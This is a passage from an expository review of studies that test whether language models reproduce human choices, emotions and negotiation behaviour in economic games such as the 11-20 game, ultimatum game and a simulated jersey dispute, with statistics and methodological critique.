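- A level-1 player expects the other to request 20, so requests 19 and hopes to receive 19 + 20 = 39.
- A level-2 player expects 19, so requests 18 and hopes for 38.
- A level-3 player expects 18, so requests 17 and hopes for 37.

With each step, a player gives up one certain shekel for a chance at the bonus. A level-3 player who guesses wrong gets 17 shekels.

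No single number is an equilibrium, because a player who knew the other's number would nearly always want to go one lower. In equilibrium both players randomise, and every number they use must earn the same on average. If $p_{k+1}$ is the probability that the other player requests $k+1$, then requesting $k$ earns $k+20\,p_{k+1}$ on average. Requesting 20 always earns 20, so

$$k+20\,p_{k+1}=20 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p_{k+1}=\frac{20-k}{20}.$$

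Setting k to 19, 18, 17, 16 and 15 in turn gives probabilities of 5% for requesting 20, 10% for 19, 15% for 18, 20% for 17 and 25% for 16. The remaining 25% goes to 15, because lower numbers earn too little to be worth requesting.

Gao, Burtch and colleagues (2024), in *Take Caution in Using LLMs as Human Surrogates*, ran this game 1,000 times with each of eight models between February and April 2024 and compared the answers with those of the 108 people in the original experiment. People typically requested 17. GPT-4 requested 19 essentially every time, and most of the other advanced models chose 19 or 20. GPT-3.5 spread its answers across all levels, more widely than people did. The Jensen-Shannon divergence from the human answers ranged from 0.39 for Llama-3-8B to 0.56 for Claude 3 Sonnet. These figures are consistent with the use of natural logarithms, which gives a maximum of 0.69, so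 none of the eight models came close to the human distribution.

The models also did not respond to rule changes as people do. In one variant, a player who requests 20 receives the bonus if the other requests 11, which makes 20 more attractive. People then choose 19 more often. GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus did not change their answers, and GPT-3.5's answers shifted towards 12.

Some failures came from misreading the rules. When Gao and colleagues asked for reasons, both Claude 3 models sometimes claimed that the bonus went to the player who requested one shekel *more*. Such errors may well be rarer in models released since 2024, so the scores are a poor guide to how current models would do. The human baseline also varies between groups, since another 143 people the researchers tested in the United States reasoned less deeply than the original players. Giving the models these people's demographic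 details did not make their answers more varied or more human.

Of the methods tried, only fine-tuning GPT-4o produced a distribution of choices statistically indistinguishable from the human one. The training data were the original players' choices, with reasons that the researchers reconstructed from the 2012 article, so the model was reproducing answers it had already been given.

### Fixed depth of reasoning

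The beauty contest, in which players try to guess two-thirds of the average guess, gives a second measure of reasoning depth. A level-0 player guesses 50, the middle of the range, and each higher level multiplies the previous level's guess by two-thirds, giving 33, 22 and 15. The evidence on models conflicts. *Strategic Interactions between Large Language Models-based Agents in Beauty Contests* (2024) puts its models between levels 0 and 1, shallower than people, but Gao and colleagues cite it as evidence that models reason at least as deeply as people. A later study that Teo describes found that frontier models guessed about 18, which is between levels 2 and 3 and well below the average human guess.

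Teo's June 2026 study of the Qwen 2.5 models tests whether they work out a level of reasoning for each game or play a fixed one. In the beauty contest, larger models tended to guess lower, but only if two of the six sizes are excluded. One of those two, the largest at 32 billion parameters, answered 44.4 at every temperature. This is two-thirds of two-thirds of 100, so the model may have taken two steps down from the top of the range instead of starting in the middle.

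The public goods results are more informative. Teo told models what the other players contributed on average and recorded how much they would give in reply. For each extra token in that average, the largest model, with 32 billion parameters, gave between 0.47 and 0.70 tokens more, close to the human range of 0.5 to 0.7. Smaller models responded much less. But over ten rounds, the largest model's contributions did not decline as people's do.

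As theory predicts, the same model contributed 1.8 to 3.3 tokens more when the game had no fixed end than when it had one. But when Teo announced the final round, the model kept contributing as before at all but one temperature setting, even though its choice could no longer influence later rounds. People partly cut their contributions at that point. Teo concludes that the models retrieve a contribution level that suits the type of game and keep to it, without updating their expectations as the game goes on. The behaviour fits this explanation, but Teo acknowledges that it doesn't show what the model computes internally. Larger models may behave differently, since Affonso compared 25 models and found that the larger ones do defect in the last round of a finite game.

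How simulated players use the history of play also affects how well they predict people's choices. *Can LLMs Replace Economic Choice Prediction Labs?* (Shapira, Madmon and colleagues, 2026) studied a game in which a travel agent recommends a hotel each round by showing the customer one review, which may be misleading. The researchers trained simple statistical predictors on the choices of language models playing the customer. The predictors forecast real customers' decisions well, and did better when the simulated customers reacted to the agent's past honesty as people do. Accuracy fell when the models saw only the last one or two rounds.

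### Larger stakes

Steffen Andersen and colleagues (2011) had villagers in north-east India play the ultimatum game for stakes of 20 to 20,000 rupees, the largest worth about 1,600 hours of local wages. Proposers offered a smaller share as the stakes rose. In *Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games*, Polachek, Romano and Tonguc (2026) repeated the experiment with ten language models, adding a stake of 200,000 rupees and a dictator version. They ran each model 150 times in every condition.

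Polachek and colleagues count a model as strategic if it offers more as a proposer than it gives as a dictator, because a proposer who fears rejection should offer more. Five of the ten models met this criterion.

| Proposer | Average ultimatum offer | More than as dictator? |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 45% | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 38% | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 37% | No |
| GPT-4o | 34% | No |
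| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 28% | Yes, except at the highest stake |
| GPT-4 | 23% | No |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 20% | Yes |
| People in the 2011 experiment | 19% | – |
| Kimi K1.5 | 6% | No |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | Yes |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 2% | No |

Strategic play rarely coincided with human-like play in these results. DeepSeek-R1 passed the strategic test but offered only a fifth as much as people did. GPT-4's offers were close to the human average, but it failed the test. Newer models did not reliably do better on the test, since GPT-3.5 Turbo passed and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did not. Only Gemini 1.5 Pro lowered its offers steadily as the stakes rose, and its offers were tiny throughout. Telling the proposer about existing wealth of 493 rupees reduced offers in nine of the ten models, whereas the human experiment found no significant effect of wealth.

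The average human offer of 19% is well below the usual 40% because the original instructions included the argument that a responder who wants money should accept any offer, so a proposer should offer as little as possible. The models were given the same argument, which is longer in the ultimatum instructions than in the dictator ones, so a model that simply followed it might offer less in the ultimatum game. Polachek and colleagues attribute the five failures to weak strategic reasoning, but some could have occurred because the models followed the argument.

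### Why the studies disagree

Llama can reproduce human cooperation in 121 games, but nearly every method fails to reproduce human choices in the 11-20 game. Both experiments are one-shot, so the difference between single and repeated play can't explain the conflict. However, the Llama result can't be assumed to hold in repeated games, because Teo's models reacted to other players as people do and still didn't match the path of human play over ten rounds.

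The results depend partly on the choice of model. Llama's 8-billion-parameter model was the closest to people of the three that Cera Palatsi and colleagues tested, and its immediate predecessor was the closest of the eight tested in the 11-20 game. But *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) tested the same versions of Llama and Qwen, along with GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, on five decisions from the MobLab games. Its results make it hard to call any model human-like or rational in general. For example, Qwen had stayed close to the equilibrium in the 121 games, but as dictator it gave away more than people do, even though the equilibrium is to give nothing.

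Llama's choices in that study varied almost as much as people's. The average standard deviation of its choices, as a share of the available range, was 0.218, compared with 0.231 for people, 0.110 for Qwen, 0.054 for GPT-4o and 0.030 for DeepSeek-V3. Some of Llama's variation may be noise, given how random its short answers were in the cooperation games. Llama also did worst on the typicality test that Mei and colleagues devised, failing it for two of the five decisions. GPT-4o passed for all five, even though it gave exactly half as dictator in every run.

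Some games are harder to simulate than others. In a game with only two options, a model that matches the human cooperation rate has matched the whole distribution of choices. In the 11-20 game, it has to spread its answers over ten numbers in the right proportions. The results from the 121 games also don't show whether the simulated players are consistent. Because each run started afresh, a cooperation rate of 40% could come from a stable minority of cooperators, as it partly does among people, or from a model that picks at random each time. Familiarity with a game may also affect how well models simulate it, since the models Gao and colleagues tested could recite the rules of the beauty contest but almost never those of the 11-20 game.

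The two teams also handled bad answers differently, which may matter as much as the models or the games. Cera Palatsi and colleagues discarded answers based on faulty logic, while Gao and colleagues kept answers based on misread rules because they wanted to know what a researcher would get from the model. Filtering would not have improved GPT-4's results, though, since it still answered 19 when Gao and colleagues told it to think step by step. Question format also has large effects. In 55% of Wang and colleagues' comparisons, switching from an open question to a list of options significantly changed a model's average choice.

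The Llama result therefore supports only the claim that a small model, with careful prompting and filtering, can predict how often people cooperate in simple one-shot games. It gives little reason to expect the same model to reproduce the spread of human choices in a game with more options.

### Equilibrium play and the instructions

A model that plays closer to the equilibrium than people do may be reasoning well but simulating people poorly. In the beauty contest, people's guesses average about 37, so the best guess against them is two-thirds of that, about 24, and the equilibrium guess of 0 would do badly. A guess of 18, like those of the frontier models, is closer to winning than the average human guess, but it poorly represents what a person would guess. Whether it counts as a success depends on whether the researcher wants the model to play well or to play as people typically do.

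Many researchers never tell the model which of these they want. Cera Palatsi and colleagues used the default instruction, "You are a helpful assistant", and described the game. Qwen's near-equilibrium play is a reasonable response to that prompt, but it would mislead anyone who used Qwen as a simulated participant. Asking for human behaviour doesn't reliably help. In the 11-20 game, GPT-4 requested 19 whether the prompt called it a human player or a rational one. GPT-3.5's answers clustered around 15 in both roles, a number that people rarely choose. Polachek and colleagues told all their models to respond as if human, and in one version repeated this at the end of the prompt. The repetition raised the offers of seven models, moving four of them further above the human average.

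A single choice is also weak evidence of what kind of player a model is. As responder in the ultimatum game, GPT-4o was willing to accept $1 in every run by Wang and colleagues, as a selfish, rational player would. But in the dictator game, it gave away half the money. Both choices make sense for a player who likes equal shares and dislikes waste, since rejecting an offer destroys money.

Junqué de Fortuny and Cappelli (2025), in *LLMs as Strategic Agents*, propose separating what a player believes the other will do, how it evaluates its options, and what it then chooses. This separation helps explain errors in the 11-20 game. GPT-4's stated reason for requesting 19 was that the other player might follow a common instinct and request 20. If that was its belief, 19 was the correct reply, and the error was in its prediction of how people play. A Claude 3 model that requested 20 to collect a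 bonus for the higher number had misread the rules. Better information about human players might fix the first error but not the second. However, stated reasons are uncertain evidence. Gao and colleagues found that GPT-4 gave a reason that its choices in another version of the game contradicted.

Models' beliefs about the opponent can also differ from people's in ways no one intended. Cuhel, Za and Panos analysed more than 200,000 decisions by seven frontier models in *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents*. The models cooperated more when they could infer that the other player's choices would match their own, whether that player was a copy of the model or a stranger. A person facing an anonymous stranger seldom has reason to infer this. A prompt that mentions only "the other player" doesn't specify whether the model is facing a person or something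 like itself.

DeepSeek-R1 writes out its reasoning before it answers. In the stakes experiment, it wrote that people often reject low offers as unfair, then tried to work out the lowest offer that would be accepted. Although the prompt had told it to respond as a human, it used typical human behaviour to predict the responder's reaction and chose its own offer as a profit-maximiser would.

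## Emotion and costly choices

In the stakes experiment, DeepSeek-R1 recognised that a low offer might offend the other player. A model can also express an emotion, for example by writing an angry reply. Neither ability shows that emotion affects the model's choices. A responder in the ultimatum game can see that a $2 offer is insulting, say so, and still take the money. To test whether emotion affects choices, researchers have to change the emotion and see whether the choice changes, preferably when acting on the emotion means giving something up.

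Researchers have introduced emotion in three main ways. They tell the model that it is angry, ask it to report how it feels, or alter its activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing text.

### Telling the model how it feels

The early work used prompts to assign emotions to models. In *EAI* (2024), Mozikov, Severin and colleagues told 11 models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, that they felt anger, disgust, fear, happiness or sadness. Some prompts gave no reason for the emotion, some blamed the other player and some blamed an unrelated event. The cause matters in people. In one study, disgust at an opponent lowered offers in the ultimatum game, while disgust at something else did not.

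In the prisoner's dilemma, anger and fear led to more defection and happiness to more cooperation, as in people. The models matched people less closely in the bargaining games. Each model was compared with people on five emotions in three roles (dictator, proposer and responder), making 15 comparisons. In English, GPT-3.5 and Mixtral-8x7B did best, changing their behaviour in the same direction as people in nine of the 15, while GPT-4 did so in four. Guessing "up" or "down" at random would get 7.5 right on average. An earlier version of the study, *The Good, the Bad, and the Hulk-like GPT* (2024), described GPT-3.5 as strongly aligned with people, especially in bargaining, which these counts hardly support.

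A model told "you are angry" may simply play an angry character. In *Can Induced Emotion Bias LLM Behaviors in Sequential Decision Making?*, Ho, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tried to avoid this by having each model write a scene of about 100 words that would make it angry, such as a friend losing a job unjustly, without naming the emotion. They then placed the scene in the conversation as the model's own answer to a question about how it was feeling, and started the Iowa Gambling Task.

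In this task, a player repeatedly picks a card from one of four decks. Two decks pay $100 a card, but their penalties are large enough that the player loses money over time. The other two pay $50 a card and leave the player with a profit. Players have to learn this from their wins and losses, so the task shows how emotion affects learning as well as single choices. The score is the number of picks from the good decks minus the number from the bad ones.

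In July 2026, Ho and colleagues tested four open models (Qwen3-4B, Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-oss-20b), each with three ways of keeping track of past rounds. Anger made a significant difference in 2 of 48 comparisons across these 12 combinations and four measures of performance, about as many as chance would produce. They conclude that induced emotion has no stable average effect.

The study could have missed moderate effects, though. The tests could reliably detect only shifts of at least three or four picks in a block of 20 in the setup with the most human-like learning curve, where the model keeps rewriting a short note on its strategy. Anger lowered the average profit in 10 of the 12 combinations, by about 6 percentage points overall. The combinations shared the same payoff schedules, so they aren't independent evidence, but a small harmful effect remains possible.

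After finding no general pattern, Ho and colleagues looked at particular settings and found mixed effects. In the simplest setup, the angry scene made Qwen2.5-7B settle on one deck about 11 rounds earlier and GPT-oss-20b settle later. In the note-writing setup, GPT-oss-20b recovered less from a bad start. Because so many comparisons were possible, these results need a fresh test.

Ho and colleagues contrast their results with a 2008 experiment in which mood did affect people's early play. But that experiment compared happy and sad moods, while the significance tests on models compare anger with a neutral condition. It is also uncertain how the scenes affected the models. Three people identified the intended emotion in 95% of the scenes they read, which validates the text. The models rated the scenes too, but they were told to rate the emotion in the text, not their own. So the lack of an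 average effect could mean that emotion doesn't influence the models' play, or that the scenes never put them in anything like an angry state.

### Asking the model how it feels

*Outraged AI* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2025) makes the most detailed comparison between models and people. It uses third-party punishment, in which an observer pays to penalise someone for treating a stranger unfairly. The observer loses nothing from the unfair treatment and gains no money by punishing it. Earlier human studies link the decision to punish to anger and similar feelings.

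One player splits 30 points with another, either equally or by keeping 16 to 20 of them. The observer holds 10 points and can give up a number fixed for that round, from 0 to 9, to cut the first player's earnings to zero. Each participant faced all 60 combinations of split and cost. Participants rated the valence (pleasantness) and arousal (intensity) of their feelings from −100 to 100, once after seeing the split and again after deciding.

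Liu and colleagues recruited 1,159 human participants, 1,017 for the main study and 142 for a follow-up. For each person in the main study, they then wrote a persona with the same age, gender and five psychological test scores. They gave each persona to GPT-3.5 Turbo, o3-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1, which produced 4,068 simulated participants, and ran the simulations in June and July 2025.

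People weighed unfairness against cost. They punished more as the split became less equal, and a rise in cost of one standard deviation, about 3 points, cut their odds of punishing by 55%, even though a point was worth only a hundredth of a yuan to them. The models behaved more as if they were applying a rule. Their rate of punishment jumped when the first player kept 16 points instead of 15, then stayed about as high up to 20. They also responded less to cost than people did, and GPT-3.5 punished more when punishment cost more.

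The models also punished far more often than people did. The odds of punishment were 12 times the human odds for o3-mini, 35 times for GPT-3.5 and 45 times for DeepSeek-R1. If people punished half the time, a model with 12 times their odds would punish 92% of the time. Excessive punishment can also distort simulations of groups. In the public goods games of *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026), contributions fell furthest among the models that spent the most on punishment, the opposite of the usual human pattern.

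After unfair splits, the models' emotion ratings were 19 to 48 points more negative than people's. For every model except GPT-3.5, these ratings predicted the model's punishment decisions better than people's ratings predicted theirs. As the cost of punishing rose, emotion explained less of people's punishment but more of the punishment by o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, the two models that reason at length before answering.

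Such links don't show that feelings cause punishment, since an unfair split could produce both the bad rating and the decision to punish. Liu and colleagues therefore ran the task again without asking about feelings. The table compares the effect of being asked about feelings with the strength of the link between reported valence and punishment, with odds calculated from the coefficients in their statistical model.

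| Participants | Correlation between valence and punishment | Odds of punishing when asked about feelings, relative to not being asked |
|---|---|---|
| People | −0.19 | 2 times |
| o3-mini | −0.73 | 2 times |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.62 | 5 times |
| DeepSeek-V3 | −0.44 | 11 times |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | −0.10 | 169 times |

The human follow-up had fewer rounds and more unequal splits, so the human and model figures in the last column are only roughly comparable. Liu and colleagues present the result as the first causal evidence that emotion guides moral decisions in language models.

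The experiment does show that the request changes the choice, but it doesn't show that an emotion is responsible. A model's self-report is text, and everything the model writes afterwards depends on the text before it. If s is the split and c the cost, the model chooses according to P(punish | s, c) when nobody asks about feelings. When somebody does, it chooses according to

$$P(\text{punish}\mid s,\,c,\,q,\,r),$$

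where q is the question and r is the model's own answer, such as "valence: −80, arousal: 70". In human writing, people who have just described themselves as furious often retaliate. A program that predicts text would therefore tend to punish more after such a line, whether or not it was in any emotional state when it produced the line. Liu and colleagues argue that their manipulation rules out an association merely inherited from training text, but the added line could trigger exactly that kind of association.

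The researchers tested whether the act of reporting alone increased punishment. Instead of rating their feelings, 66 people solved sums and clicked on the answers on an identical grid, and their rate of punishment did not change. The pause, the effort or the clicking is therefore unlikely to have caused the increase in people. The question about feelings may still have drawn attention to the unfairness, or hinted that the researchers expected a reaction.

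The article reports arithmetic results only for people. Running the same control on models could rule out the longer prompt, the extra step and the two numbers as causes, but it could not separate an emotional state from emotional words, because sums involve neither. One better test would be to insert an emotional report that another model wrote, or to replace an angry report with a calm one. If another model's angry report raised punishment as much as the model's own, the text alone would be enough to explain the effect.

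The differences between models also fit poorly with the emotional explanation. If the question works by making an existing emotion influence the choice, it should have the most effect on models whose reported feelings and choices are closely linked. In the table, the effect is larger where that link is weaker. This is weak evidence, since there are only four models and GPT-3.5 may have punished so often that its choices varied too little for its ratings to explain much. Whatever the mechanism, researchers who ask simulated participants about their feelings should expect the question to change the participants' choices.

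### Adding an emotion to the activations

Activation steering changes the model's internal state without adding emotional words to the prompt. Lin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *On Emotion-Sensitive Decision Making of Small Language Model Agents*, started with short descriptions of events that crowd workers had matched to anger, joy, fear, disgust, sadness or surprise. They ran these through a model and recorded its activations at each layer, the successive stages at which the model processes text. By comparing the activations for one emotion with the average for the others, they extracted a direction, s, meant to represent that emotion. While the model was making a decision, they added this direction to its activations, h, in the middle third of its layers:

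$$\tilde h = h+\alpha s$$

The number α sets the strength. Lin and colleagues did this in 23 open models of up to about 4 billion parameters. They used seven games: the prisoner's dilemma, the trust and ultimatum games, the beauty contest, a sealed-bid auction, a stag hunt (where cooperating pays only if others do too) and an escalation game (where bidders keep raising to avoid wasting what they have already bid). To make the models less likely to recognise a textbook problem, they set the games in workplace stories and in scenes from the strategy games Diplomacy and StarCraft II.

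They measured how far choices moved, and how far they moved in the human direction:

$$\text{NDM}=\mathbb E\left[\frac{|y_e-y_0|}{R}\right],\qquad \text{NAD}=\mathbb E\left[\frac{d\,(y_e-y_0)}{R}\right]$$

Here $y_0$ is the choice without steering, $y_e$ the choice with it, and R the range of possible answers. The value of d is +1 if the emotion is expected to raise people's choices, −1 if it is expected to lower them, and 0 if no clear effect is expected. Lin and colleagues based these expectations on a review of human studies and, in some cases where the evidence was sparse or mixed, on psychological theory.

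Averaged over the 23 models, steering moved choices by 22% of the range when the models answered without step-by-step reasoning, but the net movement in the human direction was only 3% of the range. NAD is an average distance, so it doesn't directly measure how often choices moved in the human direction. If all shifts were the same size and d were never 0, about 56% of shifts would have gone in the human direction and 44% against it. The true share in the human direction could be somewhat higher, because d is 0 for 19 of the 42 combinations of game and emotion.

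Lin and colleagues also steered the models with random directions, which moved choices by 23% of the range, the same as the emotion directions. Most of the movement therefore seems to come from disturbing the model rather than from the emotion. But random steering had an average NAD of about zero, so the emotion directions appear to carry a little relevant information. This was clearest for the ultimatum responder, where Zamba2-2.7B's choices moved by 46% of the range, with a net movement of 33% in the human direction. In the escalation game, no model's net movement was more than about 2% in either direction.

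Emotional steering had more effect on 18 of the 23 models when they reasoned step by step. Lin and colleagues suggest that an emotional bias builds up as the model reasons. But random steering also had more effect with reasoning, so the models may just be more sensitive to any disturbance when they reason.

It is also doubtful that the directions produced the intended emotions. As a check, Lin and colleagues steered one layer at a time in the Qwen2.5 models and asked the models what they felt. At a strength of 1, within the range used in the games, steering towards anger made "anger" the most likely answer in 20 of 88 layers. Steering towards sadness, fear, disgust or surprise did not make the intended emotion the most likely answer in any layer. Much stronger steering helped, but "fear" was still the most likely answer in at most 7 layers. Steering many layers at once, as in the games, may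 work better.

Steering can shift choices coherently across games. *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* (2026) took a direction from the dictator game and applied it in the trust game. Adding the direction raised the average investment from 16% to 43% of the money, and subtracting it lowered the investment to 3%. Answers to unrelated numerical questions hardly changed. Because the direction came from a game about sharing money, it may transfer more easily to other games than one taken from descriptions of emotional events.

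### Responding to another player's emotion

People also react to the emotions they see in others. In *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation*, de Melo, Feng and colleagues (2026) had models play 20 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma against scripted players and showed them a picture of the other player's face after each round. A cooperative face showed joy after mutual cooperation and regret after exploiting the model. A competitive face reversed these emotions. On average, the models cooperated 55% of the time with the cooperative faces and 44% with the competitive ones.

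De Melo and colleagues compared the models with earlier human data using partial eta squared, which measures how much variation a factor explains once the other factors are set aside. For the faces, it was 0.015 in people, 0.012 in Claude 3.5, 0.030 in GPT-4o and 0.114 in Gemini 2.0 Flash. The closeness of the first three values doesn't have to mean that cooperation changed by similar amounts, because reduced variance can inflate this measure, as it does Cohen's d. In the newer Claude 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2, the other player's strategy and reputation mattered most, and emotion played a more conditional role.

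A model can do well in this experiment by treating a smile as information about what the other player will do next, without any emotion of its own.

### Whether the models have emotions

Evidence of how faithfully a model simulates people doesn't settle whether it has emotions. A simulated participant could reproduce the choices angry people make without being angry, and a model with emotions unlike human ones could simulate people badly.

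Self-reports don't settle it either. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) discounts them because the training text is full of descriptions of feelings, and because a model can play a character that claims to be conscious as easily as one that denies it. *Don't Ask* (2026) cites a stricter definition of introspection, under which the internal state must cause the report. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) tested for this causal link in November 2026 by injecting pain and emotion states into the activations of models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. The models mostly failed to report the injected states. Larger models may do better, but the result is a reason not to treat the valence ratings in the punishment study as measurements of an internal state.

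The answer also depends on what counts as an emotion. A functionalist account defines mental states by what they do, so it counts a state as emotion-like if it influences behaviour much as fear or anger does, whether or not anything is felt. Goldenberg and Gross (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, also define emotions by their functions, but their criteria are stricter. They require that the system interpret situations flexibly in context, and that this interpretation then reorganise its processing for a while, for example by narrowing attention, speeding up decisions and changing motivation. A shift in the probability of the next word is not enough for them, though they don't require a body or conscious feeling.

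By that standard, the punishment study is mainly evidence about how models interpret a situation, and the sudden jump at a split of 16 to 14 looks more like a fixed rule than a flexible judgement. The Iowa Gambling Task comes closer to testing for a lasting change in processing, because it tracks exploration and learning over many rounds. In that task, anger made one model commit to a deck sooner and another later.

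## Disputes and negotiations in conversation

In the experiments on emotion, each decision was a number or a choice between a few options. In a conversation, people also choose their words, and every message changes what the other person has to respond to. A simulated participant can therefore match people in tone, for example, but differ in how often its conversations end in agreement.

When two people haggle over a car, an angry message often signals that its sender has reached a limit, and the other side gives way. But in a dispute, where an existing relationship has gone wrong, anger tends to provoke more anger. Hale, Rakshit and colleagues (2025), in *KODIS*, drew this contrast from earlier research and built a large collection of human disputes to study it.

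### The jersey dispute

The KODIS collection covers 4,061 participants recruited online between November 2023 and June 2024. In the conversations between people, one plays a buyer and the other a seller. The buyer paid $75 for a Kobe Bryant basketball jersey for a terminally ill nephew but received a different player's. The seller insists that the website offered a Los Angeles Lakers jersey, not a particular player's, and that all sales are final. Each has posted an insulting review of the other. The instructions give the two participants different versions of events, so each has reason to think the other is lying.

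Before the chat, each player divides 100 points among four goals: the refund, the removal of the other side's review, keeping their own review, and an apology. A player's score is

$$U=\sum_i w_i\,\ell_i$$

where $w_i$ is the number of points on goal i and $\ell_i$, from 0 to 1, is how far the outcome meets it. A buyer who put 70 points on the refund and 30 on an apology would get 35 points from a partial refund alone. Players earn $3.50 for taking part and up to $3 more depending on their score. After eight messages they can make a formal offer or walk away, which leaves each side with a fixed bonus of $0.70.

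About 18% of the human disputes ended with someone walking away, compared with 3.5% in a similar collection of deal-making conversations. In the disputes where someone walked away, sellers responded to the buyer's anger with their own, and buyers then became angrier. In those that ended in agreement, sellers did not respond with anger and buyers calmed down.

### Simulating both sides

*Evaluating Behavioral Alignment in Conflict Dialogue* (Kwon, Shrestha and colleagues, September 2025) compared 248 of these human conversations with simulated ones. The researchers ran 250 disputes with each of four models from the first half of 2025: GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini, Claude-3.7-Sonnet and Gemini-2.0-Flash. One copy of the model played the buyer and another the seller.

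Each copy received the story, a list of how much weight to give each issue, and a personality. The personality covered the "Big Five" traits of agreeableness, extraversion, conscientiousness, neuroticism and openness. Each trait had two opposite poles with low, medium and high intensities, giving six levels. The researchers drew the levels at random in the proportions they found among the human players. They then picked three adjectives per trait and added "very" for high intensity or "a bit" for low.

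The simulated group therefore had about the same mix of personalities as the human group, but no simulated player represented a particular person. The study can test whether the two groups match in distribution, but not whether simulated players match individual people.

| Players | Average rounds | Disputes where someone walked away | Average difference between the two players' scores |
|---|---|---|---|
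| People | 5.5 | 13% | 33.9 |
| GPT-4.1 | 6.6 | 22% | 19.6 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 8.3 | 18% | 25.1 |
| Claude-3.7-Sonnet | 7.3 | 0% | 34.5 |
| Gemini-2.0-Flash | 11.6 | 53% | 13.5 |

At most one of Claude's 250 disputes broke down, compared with about 32 of the 248 human ones. Gemini's disputes broke down four times as often as people's. Only GPT-4.1-mini's rate is close enough to the human one for chance to explain the difference. But the human baseline is uncertain, since 18% of disputes broke down in the full collection and 13% in this subset.

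Errors this large could ruin an experiment that uses models in place of people. *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (2026) uses the jersey scenario to test whether AI mediators can calm a quarrel. If Claude-3.7-Sonnet played both sides in such a test, nearly every dispute would end in agreement with or without a mediator, so it would be hard to tell from the agreement rate whether the mediator had helped.

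Kwon and colleagues suggest that the small difference between the two players' scores in Gemini's disputes may reflect overly balanced agreements. Another explanation is that both players get the same score when one walks away, which would lower the average difference if it includes those disputes. In that case, the players' scores in Gemini's agreements alone would differ by about 29 points, compared with 39 for people.

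### Comparing the wording

The first measure uses LIWC, a program that counts words in psychological categories. Kwon and colleagues chose six categories related to tactics (insight, prosocial behaviour, affiliation, power, all-or-none language and politeness) and four related to the dispute in general (money, analytical thinking, authenticity and clout). They calculated the Jensen-Shannon divergence, D, between pairs of conversations and defined the gap as

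$$\text{gap}=\left|\,\overline{D}_{\text{human, human}}-\overline{D}_{\text{model, human}}\,\right|$$

The first term is the average distance between two human conversations, and the second is the average distance between a simulated conversation and a human one.

The second measure is linguistic entrainment, the tendency of speakers to adapt to each other's wording. For each message $a_i$ from one speaker, the researchers looked at the partner's next three messages and took the distance to the most similar one:

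$$d_i=\min_{i\le j\le i+2}\text{WMD}(a_i,c_j),\qquad \text{nCLiD}=\frac{1}{\alpha}\cdot\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}d_i$$

WMD, or word mover's distance, applies the earth mover's distance to text. It measures how far the words of one message must move to become the words of the other, on a map that places words with similar meanings close together. N is the number of messages from each speaker. Dividing by α, which reflects how different the messages in that conversation are in general, prevents two people from appearing to adapt just because they are both discussing a jersey. A lower score means more adaptation. The researchers averaged the buyer-to-seller and seller-to-buyer scores, and the gap is the difference between the human and model averages.

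### Comparing the anger

A trained classifier scored the anger in each message from 0 to 1, so each conversation became a sequence of scores. Comparing two sequences message by message would exaggerate small differences in timing. Suppose the anger scores in one dispute are 0.2, 0.8, 0.3 and in another 0.2, 0.2, 0.8, 0.3. The same outburst comes one message later in the second dispute, but the scores for the first three messages differ by 0, 0.6 and 0.5.

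Dynamic time warping stretches the sequences so that similar points line up. In its simplest form, the cost of matching the first i messages of sequence x with the first j of sequence y is

$$C(i,j)=|x_i-y_j|+\min\{C(i-1,j),\;C(i,j-1),\;C(i-1,j-1)\}$$

The three options let either sequence pause while the other advances, or let both advance together. In the example, the first 0.2 matches both of the 0.2s in the second dispute and the remaining values match one to one, so the distance is 0. A third dispute that runs 0.2, 0.8, 0.8, where nobody calms down, is 0.5 away from the first, because its final 0.8 has to be matched with the first dispute's final 0.3. Kwon and colleagues put these distances into the same gap formula as the word categories.

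They also compared the total amount of anger, using the area under each anger curve. With $A_t$ as the anger at message t and T messages in all,

$$\text{AUC}=\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\frac{A_t+A_{t+1}}{2}\cdot\frac{1}{T-1}$$

For anger scores of 0.2, 0.8 and 0.3, the area is (0.5 + 0.55)/2 = 0.525. Dividing by T − 1 makes the result close to the average anger per message, so a conversation doesn't score higher just because it is longer.

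The average for people was 0.286, and all four models scored higher. Claude scored about 0.653, which is 0.367 above the human average and more than twice as high. GPT-4.1 was the closest to people, at about 0.469. Simulated customers usually have the opposite problem of being too polite and cooperative.

### Comparing the tactics

The last measure uses a 1988 framework by William Ury, Jeanne Brett and Stephen Goldberg that distinguishes three ways of handling a dispute. People can discuss interests, meaning what each side needs and why. They can appeal to rights, such as a refund policy or a standard of fairness. Or they can use power, for example by threatening to post more bad reviews.

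The version in this study has nine labels. Proposals, concessions, statements of interests and positive expectations count as cooperative, while appeals to rights and uses of power count as competitive. Facts and remarks about procedure are neutral, and the last label covers everything else, such as "thank you". GPT-4.1 labelled every conversation, and the researchers compared the shares of the labels using the Jensen-Shannon gap.

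The table gives the gaps for all six measures. For entrainment and total anger, the human baseline is the average human score. For the others, it is the average distance between two human conversations.

| Measure | Human baseline | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4.1-mini | Gemini | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words related to tactics | 0.179 | 0.041 | 0.040 | 0.036 | 0.046 |
| Words related to the dispute | 0.128 | 0.021 | 0.043 | 0.053 | 0.021 |
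| Entrainment | 0.311 | 0.004 | 0.011 | 0.014 | 0.007 |
| Anger over time | 0.86 | 0.195 | 0.465 | 0.345 | 0.363 |
| Total anger | 0.286 | 0.183 | 0.186 | 0.212 | 0.367 |
| Tactics | 0.127 | 0.103 | 0.125 | 0.102 | 0.018 |

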